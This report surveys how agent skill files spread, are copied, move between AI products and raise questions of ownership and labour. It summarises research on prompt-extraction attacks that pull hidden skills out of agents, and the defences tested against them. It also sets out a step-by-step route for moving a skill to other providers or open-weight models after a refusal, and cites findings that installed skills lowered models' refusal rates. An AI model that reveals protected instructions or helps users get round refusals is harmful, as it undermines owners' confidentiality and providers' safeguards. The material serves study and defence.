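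| Benchmark | Target model | Gain with GPT-5.5 editing (pp) | Gain with the target editing (pp) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4 | 7.1 | 62% |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 nano | 19.0 | 11.9 | 63% |
| Question answering | GPT-5.4 mini | 4.3 | 2.4 | 56% |
| Question answering | GPT-5.4 nano | 19.0 | 14.1 | 74% |

The weaker models recovered 56% to 74% of the gain on their own. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on tasks with known answers, and GPT-5.5 added the rest. The test covers only two benchmarks and two models from one company. The result also doesn't apply to cases like *CoEvoSkills*, where the target model receives a procedure the stronger model already worked out.

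To limit distillation, AI companies commonly forbid customers in their terms of service to train competing models on a product's outputs, and they watch for accounts that collect outputs in bulk. It is unclear how far these limits apply to skills. A ban on training wouldn't obviously apply, because installing a skill doesn't train a model, but a broader ban on using outputs to build competing products might.

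Monitoring would probably also catch less. An automated method that sends millions of tokens to a closed model could stand out, but someone who refines a skill over a few working sessions looks like any other customer. Once the file exists, people can copy it to other models without using the original one again. Even if a company kept its strongest model out of the process, the results in *SKILLOPT* suggest that weaker models could still get more than half of the benefit by practising on their own.

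## How do skills spread between users and organisations?

Skills mostly spread when someone copies a whole collection from one software project into another, and most of the copies then stay unchanged. By July 2026, public GitHub repositories held 3.8 million SKILL.md files, about half of them exact duplicates. A few repositories supply nearly all the copies that researchers can trace, and popularity on GitHub is a poor guide to which ones.

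### Copying, installing and bundling

The simplest way to pass on a skill is to copy its folder. Many developers keep their skills in public repositories, where anyone can copy a folder into their own project. The copy works straight away, but it usually contains no record of where it came from.

An installer automates the copying. To install one of NVIDIA's skills, for example, a user types `npx skills add nvidia/skills` and picks from a list. NVIDIA maintains its skills alongside the products they belong to and copies them all into one public catalogue every day. According to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, anyone can publish a skill in their own GitHub repository, and skills.sh lists it once people install it, without the author submitting anything. Vercel therefore calls the site a leaderboard rather than a registry, although people use it as a registry.

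One plugin can install a whole set of skills, but publishers may still have to prepare more than one version of it. The open-source project Apache Magpie ships its skills with both the common Agent Plugins manifest and product-specific ones because, as of August 2026, no single manifest worked in every product.

Large organisations also adopt outside skills. Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, keeps other people's skills in its public code. Flutter's *Third-Party Agent Skills* requires a separate folder for each source repository, and two of the four folders hold collections by individual developers. A procedure that one programmer wrote can therefore guide agents working on a Google product. The folder names also record where the skills came from, information that most copies don't preserve.

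### Counting the files

Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *GitSkills*, with 3,797,117 files in 282,200 repositories belonging to 195,841 accounts. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so they split the search by file size until each slice fell below the limit. GitHub's own estimate for the same search was about 349,000 files.

The files contained 1,877,981 different texts. If one file for each text counts as the original, the other 50.5% of the files are exact copies. The comparison covers only SKILL.md, so two matching skills may come with different scripts. Destefanis and colleagues didn't try to establish which file came first.

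They describe the total as a lower bound. GitHub's search leaves out private and inactive repositories, most forks (copies of a repository that GitHub links to the original) and every branch except the default. Many skills also never enter a repository. According to Vercel's documentation, users can install a skill in one project, where the whole team can share it, or in their home folder, for use in all their projects. GitHub's *gh skill install* offers the same choice.

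| How someone gets a skill | Does the GitHub count include it? | Does skills.sh count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the folder into a public project | Usually | No |
| Installs it in a public project with Vercel's tool | Usually | Yes, unless reporting is off |
| Installs it in their home folder with Vercel's tool | No | Yes, unless reporting is off |
| Installs it in their home folder with GitHub's tool | No | No |
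| Copies it from a company's internal library | No | No |

A file in a repository is also weak evidence that anyone uses the skill, since some repositories exist only to collect skills. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) wanted to study working projects in *From Registry to Repository*, so they first removed repositories that described themselves as collections, tutorials or similar. That left 76,921 skills in 6,613 repositories. They then removed every repository with more than 18 skills, which cut the number of repositories by 11% and the number of skills by 70%. One archive held 8,187 skills, many of which may never have run.

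Installation counts also don't show whether a skill is used. According to skills.sh's *Privacy*, each installation sends Vercel the skill's name, the agent's name, an approximate time and a temporary fingerprint that prevents double counting within the hour. Vercel receives no prompts or tool calls, so it can't tell from this data whether an agent ever opened the skill. Within days of the site's launch, some people tried to inflate their counts. Vercel now looks for suspicious patterns, such as installations that arrive evenly around the clock, and can discount them or exclude the skill. Fake activity could still make the total of nearly 280 million installations too high, and the total leaves out users who turn reporting off.

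### Reconstructing who copied from whom

Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used the version history of the files in GitSkills to work out which projects had a skill first. A count taken on one date can only show which projects have it. Git, the system that stores this history, records the date of every commit, or saved set of changes, so the first commit that contains a skill shows roughly when a project acquired it. Seddik calls each acquisition an adoption and dated 2,193,119 of them from the format's first ten months.

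Finding the source is harder, because a commit doesn't record where its files came from. Seddik inferred a source only for commits that added at least ten SKILL.md files. The inferred source was the earlier adopter that already had the most of the added skills that existed elsewhere, provided it had at least half of them.

**Example: twenty new skills**

A project adds 20 skills in one commit, and 16 of them already exist in other repositories. Repository A had 12 of these, and repository B had nine. Both had at least half of the 16, but A had more, so the rule selects A as the source. The 12 skills count as transmissions from A, and the other eight count as individual adoptions.

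To test the method, Seddik used 1,534 skill folders in which an installer had recorded the source and the date. The reconstructed date was within seven days of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases. The recorded source had held the skill earlier in 99.1% of cases, so the order of events was nearly always right. But the rule selected that source in only 26.7% of cases. It usually picked a large catalogue that also contained the skill.

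Seddik concludes that the data describe distribution and not authorship. But an installer records where a copy actually came from, and in most of these cases the rule seems to have got that immediate source wrong as well as the author. The rule may be more accurate for copies people make by hand, if more of those come from catalogues, but the test can't show this. The dates are reliable, but any claim about a particular source needs caution.

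People who copy skills also sometimes remove evidence of who wrote them. Gao and colleagues examined 188 skills that projects had altered when they copied them from skills.sh. In 17.6% of them, the project had changed details about the skill's origin or distribution, typically by deleting the licence or the author's name. Projects did not often delete any other kind of content.

### Whole catalogues and a few busy sources

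Almost two thirds of the repositories in Seddik's network (64.2%) share no skills with any other repository. Among the rest, copying all or much of a catalogue is far more common than adopting a single skill. Each copied skill counts as a separate adoption, so one person's decision can add dozens to the total, and the 2.19 million adoptions reflect far fewer decisions.

Catalogues that people have already copied attract more copying. Seddik modelled which source a project copies from when it adds between 10 and 99 skills, based on each source's size, age, GitHub stars and past copies. The coefficient on the logarithm of past copies was 1.64, so a catalogue with twice as many past copies as an otherwise similar one is about three times as likely to be the source (2^1.64 ≈ 3.1). Popular individual skills also attract more copying, but less than in proportion to their popularity.

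The result is very uneven. Seddik described it with a negative binomial distribution, which epidemiologists use for outbreaks in which a few people infect many others. The distribution has two parameters, the average number of onward copies (m) and the dispersion (k). A smaller k means that fewer adoptions account for most of the copying, and Seddik's estimate is just 0.086. The share of adoptions that lead to no further copy is:

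share with no onward copy = (1 + m/k)^(−k)

If each adoption led to one further copy on average, the formula would give (1 + 1/0.086)^(−0.086) ≈ 0.80, so about 80% of adoptions would lead to no further copies. The table compares this with a case in which every adoption has the same chance of producing copies.

| Onward copies from one adoption | Same chance for every adoption | k = 0.086 |
|---|---|---|
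| None | 37% | 80% |
| 1 to 9 | 63% | 17% |
| 10 or more | Almost none | 3% |

With k = 0.086, the 3% of adoptions in the last row would produce about half of all the copies. The average of one is an assumption for this illustration. If the true average is lower, even more adoptions produce no copies.

A skill can spread widely once it reaches a source that many projects copy from. Vercel's `web-design-guidelines` reached 972 adopters, with projects copying it from earlier adopters in chains of up to 12 generations.

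GitHub stars, which users give to repositories they like or want to find again, are almost no help in identifying where copies come from. When Seddik ranked repositories using data from before April 2026, ranking by the number of past copies identified four times as many later transmissions as ranking by stars. Most of the leading sources without stars were ordinary software projects, not catalogues. Counts from a single date can also mislead. Of the 20 repositories that appeared to share the most skills, only seven stayed in the top 20 when Seddik excluded skills they had not held first.

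Copying from a public registry is less common in smaller projects. Gao and colleagues compared 23,199 skills from working projects with 18,463 skills that each had at least 20 installations on skills.sh. Of the project skills, 16.0% matched one from the site, 76.0% didn't, and the rest had no name to compare. Some unmatched skills may be copies from elsewhere, or renamed or rewritten copies. But the result suggests that developers write many of their project skills themselves, and that the large collections excluded from the study account for much of the duplication on GitHub.

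### Copies that someone has edited

Counting exact copies misses any skill that someone has reused with even one word changed. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, therefore built a detector that compares the header, instructions and code separately, then combines the results into one score. They ran it on 137,470 skills from the registry SkillsMP. Only 14.6% were redundant exact copies, but 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill. In 95.3% of the 1.06 million matching pairs, the two skills had different authors.

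Skills can be similar even when they were written independently, because two people who explain the same command-line tool will list many of the same commands. Zhu and colleagues say that their matches may include such skills. The share of skills with a match also depends on how strict the detector is, and it rose to 89.0% at the loosest setting they tried.

The 66.8% is a rough figure for two further reasons. First, the detector scored about 5 billion pairs, so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce 500,000 false matches, about half of all matches. The main benchmark had only 150 non-matching pairs, too few to measure such a low rate. Second, the largest group of linked skills contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection, which can't all be versions of one procedure. Such groups form when one skill resembles a second, the second resembles a third, and so on. The study is good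 evidence that edited copies are common, but it doesn't establish what share of skills they make up.

### What people change, and how often

Most people who copy a skill make few or no changes to it. In working projects, Gao and colleagues found 2,462 software engineering skills that matched one on skills.sh. Of these, 1,841 (75%) had almost the same text as the original when the project adopted them. Projects left 53% of the copies unchanged after adopting them.

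Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, conclude the opposite, that people rarely adopt a published skill as it is. They identified 46 types of change in forks of six popular skill repositories, but they studied only forks in which someone had edited an existing skill. They began with 67,264 forks and ended with 1,126 edited branches, so at most 2% of the forks were edited in this way. Many of the others may just be bookmarks. Even so, the sample shows what people change when they edit skills, but not how often they edit them.

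The most common change, found in 18.2% of branches, was to the skill's header, usually its description. People adapted the skill to another product or tool in 11.5% of branches and translated it in 11.5%, and some branches may include both changes. More than 60% of the branches came from one repository, obra/superpowers, so these shares may not hold for skills in general.

Gao and colleagues give examples of local changes to skills. One project replaced the software library Hilt with Koin in a skill for Android apps, because the project used Koin. Another cut a general browser skill down to one for X (formerly Twitter) and deleted nine files it no longer needed. Adopters rarely changed the instructions for dealing with the user or recovering from errors, so they usually copied any mistakes the original author had made in them.

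### Copies that fall behind

When an author improves a skill, most copies stay on the old version. Seddik found that 20.9% of copies follow a later edit of their source. Earlier research that Seddik cites found that 47% to 84% of copied code files receive security fixes made to the original. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since a security fix is more urgent than most edits to a skill.

Data from Gao and colleagues support a similar figure. For about 1,210 of the copies they studied, the original changed after adoption. About 521 of these copies had no local edits and missed the update, and another 429 had local edits and diverged from the new version. At most 260 (21%) still closely matched the original.

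In a typical week, several repositories hold the same version of a skill. Seddik checked whether they later all moved to the same new version. They did so in only 11.1% of the cases in which any of them changed, though the odds were 3.3 times higher when the same person owned all the copies.

How much a user loses by copying a skill depends on the skill and on when they copied it. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied 84,200 skills that had more than three commits each. Of these, 58.5% had changed fewer than five times since their creation, and 83.1% of successive changes came within a week of each other. Someone who copies a skill during a burst of editing may get a version the author is about to replace. The 4% of skills with more than 20 changes were mostly packages with extra documents, scripts or project files, so more parts of a copy can go out of date.

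An outdated copy can also keep a security flaw after the original is fixed, though such fixes don't always help much. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners on 876 commits that developers had intended as security improvements. One scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the commits, and the other after 10.8%. Scanners miss some real improvements, so some of the other commits may also have helped.

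Seddik describes skills as a supply chain without a registry, versions or provenance, but existing tools provide some of these. In April 2026 GitHub (2026) introduced a command that records where each skill came from, checks the source for changes and installs updates. Users can also fix a skill at one version so that later changes to the source don't affect them. Vercel's installer also has an update command. If someone copies a skill folder by hand, though, these tools have no recorded source to check.

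### Moving to another company's agent

About a third of skill copies between agent folders in different projects now cross from one product to another, such as from Claude Code's folder to Codex's. Seddik found that people often copy these skills without adapting them. Skills in other agents' folders frequently name tools that only Claude Code provides, and a manual check confirmed all 56 cases examined.

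The other studies also suggest that few people adapt a skill to the product they move it to. Gao and colleagues found that 12.2% of the altered copies they examined had changes for a different platform. Only a quarter of copies were altered at all, so these were roughly 3% of all the copies in their sample. One project, for example, removed a Claude-specific header from a skill called `implement-plan`.

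A skill may still work without being adapted. A capable model can often replace an unfamiliar file-reading tool with the one its own harness provides, but it may have no substitute for a tool that starts a separate agent. Seddik's data show where a folder went, but not whether the skill worked there. They also miss some movement between products, because harnesses such as OpenCode can read Claude Code's folder directly, without a copy.

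### Choosing which repositories to check

If a few repositories supply most copies, checking those first should stop many risky skills from spreading. Seddik tested this on past data, treating a skill as high-risk if it included executable files, advance approval for tool use or instructions to do something risky. These features make a skill capable of harm, but many useful skills have them too.

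Seddik used only the history before 1 April 2026 to rank repositories by how likely others were to copy from them. Seddik then assumed that a reviewer had removed every high-risk skill from the top 100, and counted the later adoptions this would have prevented, including copies of copies.

| Repositories to review | Later high-risk adoptions prevented |
|---|---|
| 100 with the most GitHub stars | 0.5% |
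| 100 that the model ranked highest | 14.9% |
| Best ranking with hindsight | About 25% |

Choosing repositories with the model prevented about 30 times as many adoptions as choosing the most starred ones. The model's choices also did better when Seddik moved the starting date a month earlier or later, and when he used a broader definition of high risk. Seddik recommends that platforms simply rank repositories by how many copies others have taken from them, which doesn't require the full model.

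Nobody removed any skills, so the 14.9% depends on what people would have done without them. Some would probably have found the same skill in another repository, which would make the true figure lower. Errors in identifying sources add uncertainty, since the calculation traces each copy back to a repository. The advantage over stars is large enough that it would probably remain after correcting for both problems, but the exact percentage may be wrong.

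Reviewers could extend such a check to related skills, but they would need to inspect each one. Zhu and colleagues started with 938 skills that contained security-relevant code, such as commands for attacking a database, and found 6,376 others that resembled them. Only 16% of the similarity links led to a skill with the same kind of code. In a confirmed malware campaign, most of the close matches were harmless versions of the skills that the attackers had modified.

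Edits made after copying a skill seem to add less risk than they first appear to. Wu and colleagues found that 18.6% of edited branches added text that matched a security-sensitive pattern, most often a reference to passwords or other private files. Seddik compared such edits with the exact version each person had copied and found that most of the new lines replaced similar ones. Modified copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it, but mainly because their owners had switched to another version of the skill.

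Reviewers usually have some time to act, because a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in the first week. But a single review goes out of date. Even the best possible ranking prevented only about a quarter of high-risk adoptions, because roughly half involved skills that first appeared after the starting date. Reviewers would have to keep checking the busiest sources as those sources add skills, and look in the folders of every agent, not just Claude Code's.

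## Who benefits from portability, and who loses control of their know-how?

Portable skills let a company keep its procedures when it changes AI supplier, and they let people who can't program tell an agent how to do a job. But because a skill file works in any agent, a departing employee or a competitor can use it too, and so can an employer who no longer needs the person who wrote it. The evidence for the benefits comes mostly from companies' own accounts. Researchers have measured some of the risks, though mainly in laboratory tests.

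### One library for several agents

A firm that has written 200 procedures for Claude can take them to a cheaper agent by copying a folder. Even if it stays, it may get a better price because Anthropic knows it could leave.

After copying the files, the firm would still have to test all 200 skills to find the ones that do more harm than good. If they failed as often as those in the SkVM tests, 7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 25% with a small open-weight model, there would be 14 to 50 of them.

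Block's internal library covers work such as responding to outages, reviewing code and setting up experiments, according to Jones. Its engineers use the library with Goose, Codex, Claude and Amp. Amp's maker is much smaller than the companies behind Codex and Claude, which fits the expectation that a common format helps small vendors most. But Jones gives no figures for time saved, and support for the format doesn't show that it has won small vendors any customers.

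In *I've Never Seen a Skill Gap Like This at Work*, Jozefiak (2026) approvingly quotes the software company Notion's slogan in favor of portability: "Rent the intelligence. Own the context." Notion sells a place to keep that context, so it benefits if people follow this advice.

Skills are more portable than the systems that deliver them to employees. Melvær's *Skills are how your company works, written down for agents* describes the system at Sanity, which makes content-management software. A published change to a skill reaches every employee's Claude within a few minutes. The same files can go to Codex and Cursor, but each product takes in skills differently and needs its own set-up.

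### Authors who don't program

Melvær argues that most people who know how a company operates are not comfortable with GitHub. Sanity therefore built an editor where recruiters and analysts fill in a form, which software turns into a skill folder. The editor keeps every version, so a manager can see who changed what and restore an earlier one.

At the marketing agency Brainlabs, employees in any job can submit a skill through Notion, and a person reviews it before it goes out to colleagues' agents. When engineers at BetterFutureLabs notice a recurring mistake that their code-review skill missed, they add it to the skill, and everyone gets the new version through the skill library.

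None of these accounts compares results before and after. Sanity also sells the software it describes, and Brainlabs' account is one of Notion's customer stories. The closest measurement is the 12.6-percentage-point gain on office work in SkillsBench, but its tasks were chosen to suit skills.

*Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (GW OSPO, 2026), from George Washington University's open-source office, gives an example from university administration. Duncan Brown, a vice-president at Syracuse University, wrote a skill for research budgets that contains the university's overhead rates and its funders' salary limits. A researcher describes a project in plain English and gets a completed spreadsheet.

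The researcher needs to know less about budgets than Brown does, which is the purpose of the skill but also its main risk. If the rates change and nobody updates the file, the agent will keep producing tidy budgets at the old rates, and the researcher may not notice. Brainlabs' reviewers can catch mistakes in a new skill, but someone also has to recheck the old ones. GW OSPO recommends naming a maintainer and setting review dates when a skill is first released.

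### How a procedure leaves the building

A competitor who wanted to copy a firm's way of working once had to hire its staff or question them at length. A skill library puts much of that knowledge in text. The median public skill is 687 words long, and 300 skills of that length come to about 206,000 words, or a little over a megabyte. An employee could email that to a new employer, which could load it into whatever agent it already uses.

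Some authors sell their skills. According to *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paid marketplace Claw Mart listed more than 2,000 products and reported over $100,000 in earnings for their creators. That is about $50 per listing, so the open market was still tiny.

A company that sells access to an agent may have more to lose. It can keep the skill on its own servers and let customers see only the agent's work. Two studies in 2026 tested whether that keeps the skill secret.

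### Recovering a hidden skill

In April, Wang and colleagues tried to extract a skill's text from agents through ordinary chat access. The agents ran on five commercial models in the OpenCode harness. The researchers used `find-skills`, the most popular skill on skills.sh, as a stand-in for a private skill. They sent each request up to three times and scored the reply that revealed the most.

The simplest requests produced a complete copy of SKILL.md 48% of the time, averaged over the models, and the most effective kind did so 72% of the time. Many of the other replies revealed the substance in different words. The simplest requests revealed an estimated 91% of the content on average, as scored by a model acting as judge.

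Those agents had no protection, and nobody had told them that the file was confidential, so the results are a poor guide to how a carefully defended service would perform. A short instruction to keep the skill private cut complete copies from 48% to 18%, though replies still revealed an estimated 76% of the content. A more detailed instruction, SkillGuard-5, prevented complete copies, but replies still revealed some of the substance. A filter that compared each reply with the skill also prevented complete copies. It reduced the estimated share revealed to 5% for the simplest requests, but only to 39% for the kind that was hardest to block.

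Wang and colleagues also had a model screen incoming requests. It caught all 120 attempts to extract the skill and blocked none of 120 harmless questions. That result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%. Sending requests costs little, and an attacker needs only one to succeed. At a 2.5% miss rate, someone who made 50 different attempts would have a 72% chance of getting at least one past the screen (1 − 0.975^50 ≈ 0.72), assuming that each had an independent chance.

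In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks in July and had a model infer the procedure from the steps a user can see, without ever asking for the skill. They tested three model families in three harnesses, all in their own set-up rather than on a commercial service. The table gives average success rates with no skill, with a skill a model wrote from a brief task description, with the skill rebuilt from the visible steps, and with the original.

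| Task | No skill | Skill written from the description | Rebuilt skill | Original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 71.5% | 78.6% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Treasury documents | 62.8% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Web research | 43.4% | 46.3% | 50.9% | 53.2% |
| Research-level maths | 29.3% | 31.2% | 35.1% | 36.5% |
| Simulated household chores | 91.9% | 92.1% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Average | 59.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 68.8% |

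The original skills added 9.0 points on average, and the rebuilt ones added 6.9, about three quarters as much. A model that had only the description gained 3.3 points, so not all of the rebuilt skills' gain came from the hidden skill. Watching the agent added the other 3.6 points, a little under two thirds of the original skills' 5.7-point advantage over the description alone.

The rebuilt skills reproduced much less of the originals' detail. In tests with GPT-5.4 mini, they matched only about 20% of the originals' specific rules, compared with 13.5% for the generic skills. A few rules may account for most of the benefit, or different rules may lead to the same result. Either way, an owner can lose most of a skill's commercial advantage to someone who has recovered little of its text.

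Every agent in the July tests had SkillGuard-5. Direct requests recovered nothing useful, so the defence worked better against them than it had in April, but it did nothing to stop someone from learning by watching the agent. A provider could hide more of the agent's steps, but customers need to see them to notice mistakes and interrupt the agent.

### What the law protects

Anthropic's skills for Word, PDF, PowerPoint and Excel files are a good test of what a licence can do. Willison published them in October 2025, and Anthropic has since put them in its own public repository. It describes them there as "source-available, not open source", so developers can read them but don't get an open-source licence to reuse them. The header of *Docx*, the Word skill, marks it as proprietary and refers to a separate file for the terms.

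Moltchat Agent Commons' *anthropics/skills (Anthropic official skills)*, an outside wiki, reports that all four document skills are licensed with all rights reserved and that 14 others carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The wiki reproduces the 14 in full but only describes the four. A page on SkillsMP, however, lists what appears to be a reworked version of the Word skill in another user's repository, with the proprietary notice still in its header. An agent can still load the file, because the licence field is only text.

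Licences work when people want to follow them. GW OSPO describes a skill for scientific writing that other users have copied more than a hundred times. Brown made a version of it for physicists, kept the licence, and added a file that records where the text came from and what he changed.

The legal basis for licensing a skill is less certain. In *Licensing AI Agent Skills*, Duan asked an open-source mailing list what legal basis a licence would have if prompts can't be copyrighted. Richard Fontana replied that ordinary open-source licences suit such material if copyright covers it, and that he was coming to think they suit it even when it's doubtful that copyright applies.

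Copyright protects the way an author expresses a procedure, not the procedure itself. US law explicitly excludes methods and processes, as well as AI-generated text without enough human creativity. In Europe, the author must have made free creative choices. Lawve AI's *Scripted Knowledge* cites a ruling by the EU's top court that work dictated by technical rules doesn't qualify, and concludes that a skill has a stronger claim to copyright the more it expresses its author's own expertise and style. A bare list of commands may be all an agent needs, but it would have one of the weakest claims.

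Trade-secret law can protect the method too. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's directive, both from 2016, cover information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing a skill in a registry ends that protection. Both laws allow people to discover a secret independently, or to work it out from a product they obtained lawfully, unless they have agreed not to.

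| What someone does | Copyright | Trade-secret law | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a private SKILL.md and uses it unchanged | Probably helps, if the text is original enough | Helps, if the owner guarded it | Helps against employees and customers who agreed to secrecy |
| Rewrites the private skill in new words | Helps little | Helps, if the owner guarded it | Same |
| Works out the method by watching the agent | Helps little | Probably doesn't help | Helps, if the terms of service forbid it |

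Most of these answers depend on the country and the facts. It is also unclear whether persuading an agent to reveal its instructions counts as improper access or as allowable study of a product. A company that hosts a private skill would be unwise to rely on secrecy law without clear terms of service.

Loading a skill into a vendor's product doesn't by itself give up any rights to it. Anthropic's terms, for example, let users keep whatever rights they already hold in the material they submit, though this doesn't help an author who had none.

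### Tracing a reworked copy

An owner who wants to enforce a licence first has to find the copy. *SkillTrace*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), compares two skills in three respects: their wording, their code, and how they operate, meaning when they start, what order the steps come in and which tools and files they use. For each comparison, the researchers set a threshold that only 5% of independently written skills for the same job would exceed. They then divide each similarity by its threshold and take the highest result:

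score = max(wording ÷ 0.172, code ÷ 0.139, operation ÷ 0.406)

The system flags a pair of skills that scores 1 or more. Suppose a competitor completely rewrites the `expense-report` skill, and the two versions have similarities of 0.15 in wording, 0.10 in code and 0.60 in operation. These give scores of 0.87, 0.72 and 1.48. The system flags the pair because the steps still match, even though the text no longer does.

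The benchmark had 820 copies that someone had reworked, mostly with a language model, and 751 pairs of independent skills. SkillTrace caught 88% of the copies overall and 78% of those that a model had fully rewritten. A simpler comparison of the words in the whole package caught only 32% of the full rewrites. But SkillTrace also flagged as copies about 10% of independent skills that did the same job, and 12% of skills a model had written from a description without seeing the original.

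False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real registry, where copies are a smaller share of the total. If an owner checked 100 skills that do the same job as hers and two were copies, SkillTrace would probably catch both, but it would also flag about ten that weren't copies, and she would have to inspect all twelve.

In an audit of 36,446 public skills, 49 of the 50 most popular had at least one suspected copy. SkillTrace and a simpler comparison both flagged the same 357 suspected copies, and SkillTrace alone flagged another 18. A basic tool can therefore find most of the copying around popular skills, and open licences allow much of it.

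Chen and colleagues state that the system does not detect legal infringement. When a skill has been fully rewritten, the system's best evidence is that the steps match, but the steps are the part of a skill that copyright protects least. That evidence would be more useful in a trade-secret case, though the owner would also have to show that the other party had access to the original.

### Employees asked to write down their work

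Employers and employees can also disagree about who should control a procedure. This disagreement became public in China in 2026 with Colleague Skill, a GitHub project that turns a person's messages and files into a manual for an agent. The project gained more than 6,600 stars in five days. The World of Chinese's *Social Chinese* (2026) traces the trend to Agent Skills and its adoption as a cross-platform standard.

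Its developer, Zhou Tianyi, has given two explanations for it. The South China Morning Post reports that he told one newspaper he wanted to spare people repetitive work. He told another that it was a provocation aimed at companies that make staff automate their own jobs, according to The Insider's *Китайских работников IT-сферы массово заставляют тренировать собственных ИИ-заменителей*. That article is a Russian summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on Chinese technology companies that ask employees to document their work for agents.

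A written procedure helps an employer keep a worker's know-how after the worker leaves. Hancheng Cao of Emory University told MIT Technology Review that companies also learn which parts of a job they can standardise and which still need human judgement. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) reports that a gaming media company in Shandong kept an AI version of an employee after he resigned, and that colleagues could go on asking it questions.

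Workers worry that they are training their replacements. One developer said that documenting his job made him feel reduced to a set of modules. A product manager in Beijing released a tool that rewrites such documentation into useless generalities, with light, medium and heavy settings depending on how closely the boss is checking. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports that some workers now withhold what they know even from colleagues, in case the company uses it to train AI.

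In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this reluctance with 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources. Each participant completed a simulated task from their field, a model extracted a skill from their work, and the participant decided whether a company could store it for reuse. Of the 31 told that human colleagues would use the skill, 30 agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of the 30 told that AI systems would use it (76.7%).

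The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but it would have missed the usual threshold if one more person in the AI group had agreed (p = 0.053). The participants also had no job at stake, so real employees might be more reluctant, or might feel unable to refuse. Participants in the AI group expected to lose more control and influence, and their willingness to share depended more on keeping control of their work and getting credit for it. A company could offer both by letting authors correct or withdraw a skill and by keeping their names on it.

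The law gives employees little to bargain with. In many countries the employer owns the copyright in what staff write as part of their job, which would normally include a skill. An employee who takes her own procedures to a new firm may therefore be infringing copyright, even though the files would work there. In *When workers become 'skills'*, Qian and Yu (2026) point out that data-protection law covers personal data and intellectual-property law covers authored works, but neither clearly covers a person's judgement or way of working. They want workers to have a say in whether a company captures their judgement and ways of working, and to share in the benefits of reuse.

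Employees have more bargaining power when their knowledge is hard to write down. O'Connor's *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* describes a test at the investment firm Bridgewater, where general-purpose models identified relevant financial news correctly only about half the time. Improving the written instructions didn't help. A smaller model that the firm trained with its experts' help was right about 85% of the time. That training required the experts' cooperation, which they could exchange for better pay or more interesting work. An employee whose job can be described in a 700-word file has less to bargain with once the company has the file.

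## What happens to safeguards when a procedure can move to any model?

A company that hosts an AI model can refuse a request, filter it or close the customer's account. None of these safeguards moves with a skill. If one provider refuses a request, the user can load the same skill folder into a competitor's agent, or into an agent that runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

How much this matters depends on whether skills add much ability on dangerous tasks, and there is little evidence on that. Public registries screen mostly for skills that attack the person who installs them, and less for skills that help a user harm somebody else.

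### The argument step by step

A developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, finds that they fall below its limits, and releases the model. Months later, someone publishes a skill for a task the model used to fail. A user asks a hosted agent to apply it for a harmful purpose. When the provider refuses, the user tries other providers and finally an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off.

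| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The developer tests the model before release | The tests don't already include instructions as good as the later skill |
| The skill adds ability | It does so on dangerous tasks as well as ordinary ones |
| Another provider runs what the first refused | Providers refuse different things |
| An open-weight model is available as a last resort | That model is good enough to carry out the procedure |

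No person or organisation seems to have made the whole argument, though several have made parts of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. It warns that developers can't retract published weights or see how people use them, and that users can remove a model's safety training with a little further training. But it is about releasing models, and it lists many benefits of openness alongside the risks.

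The second assumption has the weakest support. SkillsBench shows that good skills help with many kinds of ordinary work, but its gain in cybersecurity came entirely from two defensive tasks, so it provides little evidence about attacks.

Some evidence suggests that providers refuse different things. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for workplace agents, counted how often a provider's filter ended a run. On one suspicious task, filters stopped Gemini 4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all three attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in two. They never stopped any of the eight models from OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance. Filters ended only 10 of 13,500 runs, but this count excludes cases in which the model itself declined. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that refusal rates varied widely among six models and that, on average, the models refused harmful requests less often when a relevant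 skill was installed.

The last step has better evidence, which also shows that a user gives up some capability by switching. In July 2026 two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

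The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have them on. Someone who moved from a US model to Kimi K3 would escape those safeguards but lose a good deal of ability. A skill might make up some of the loss. On SkillsBench's ordinary tasks, GLM 5.1 with skills outperformed GPT-5.5 without them, but nobody appears to have shown a similar result for attacks.

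### What developers have to test

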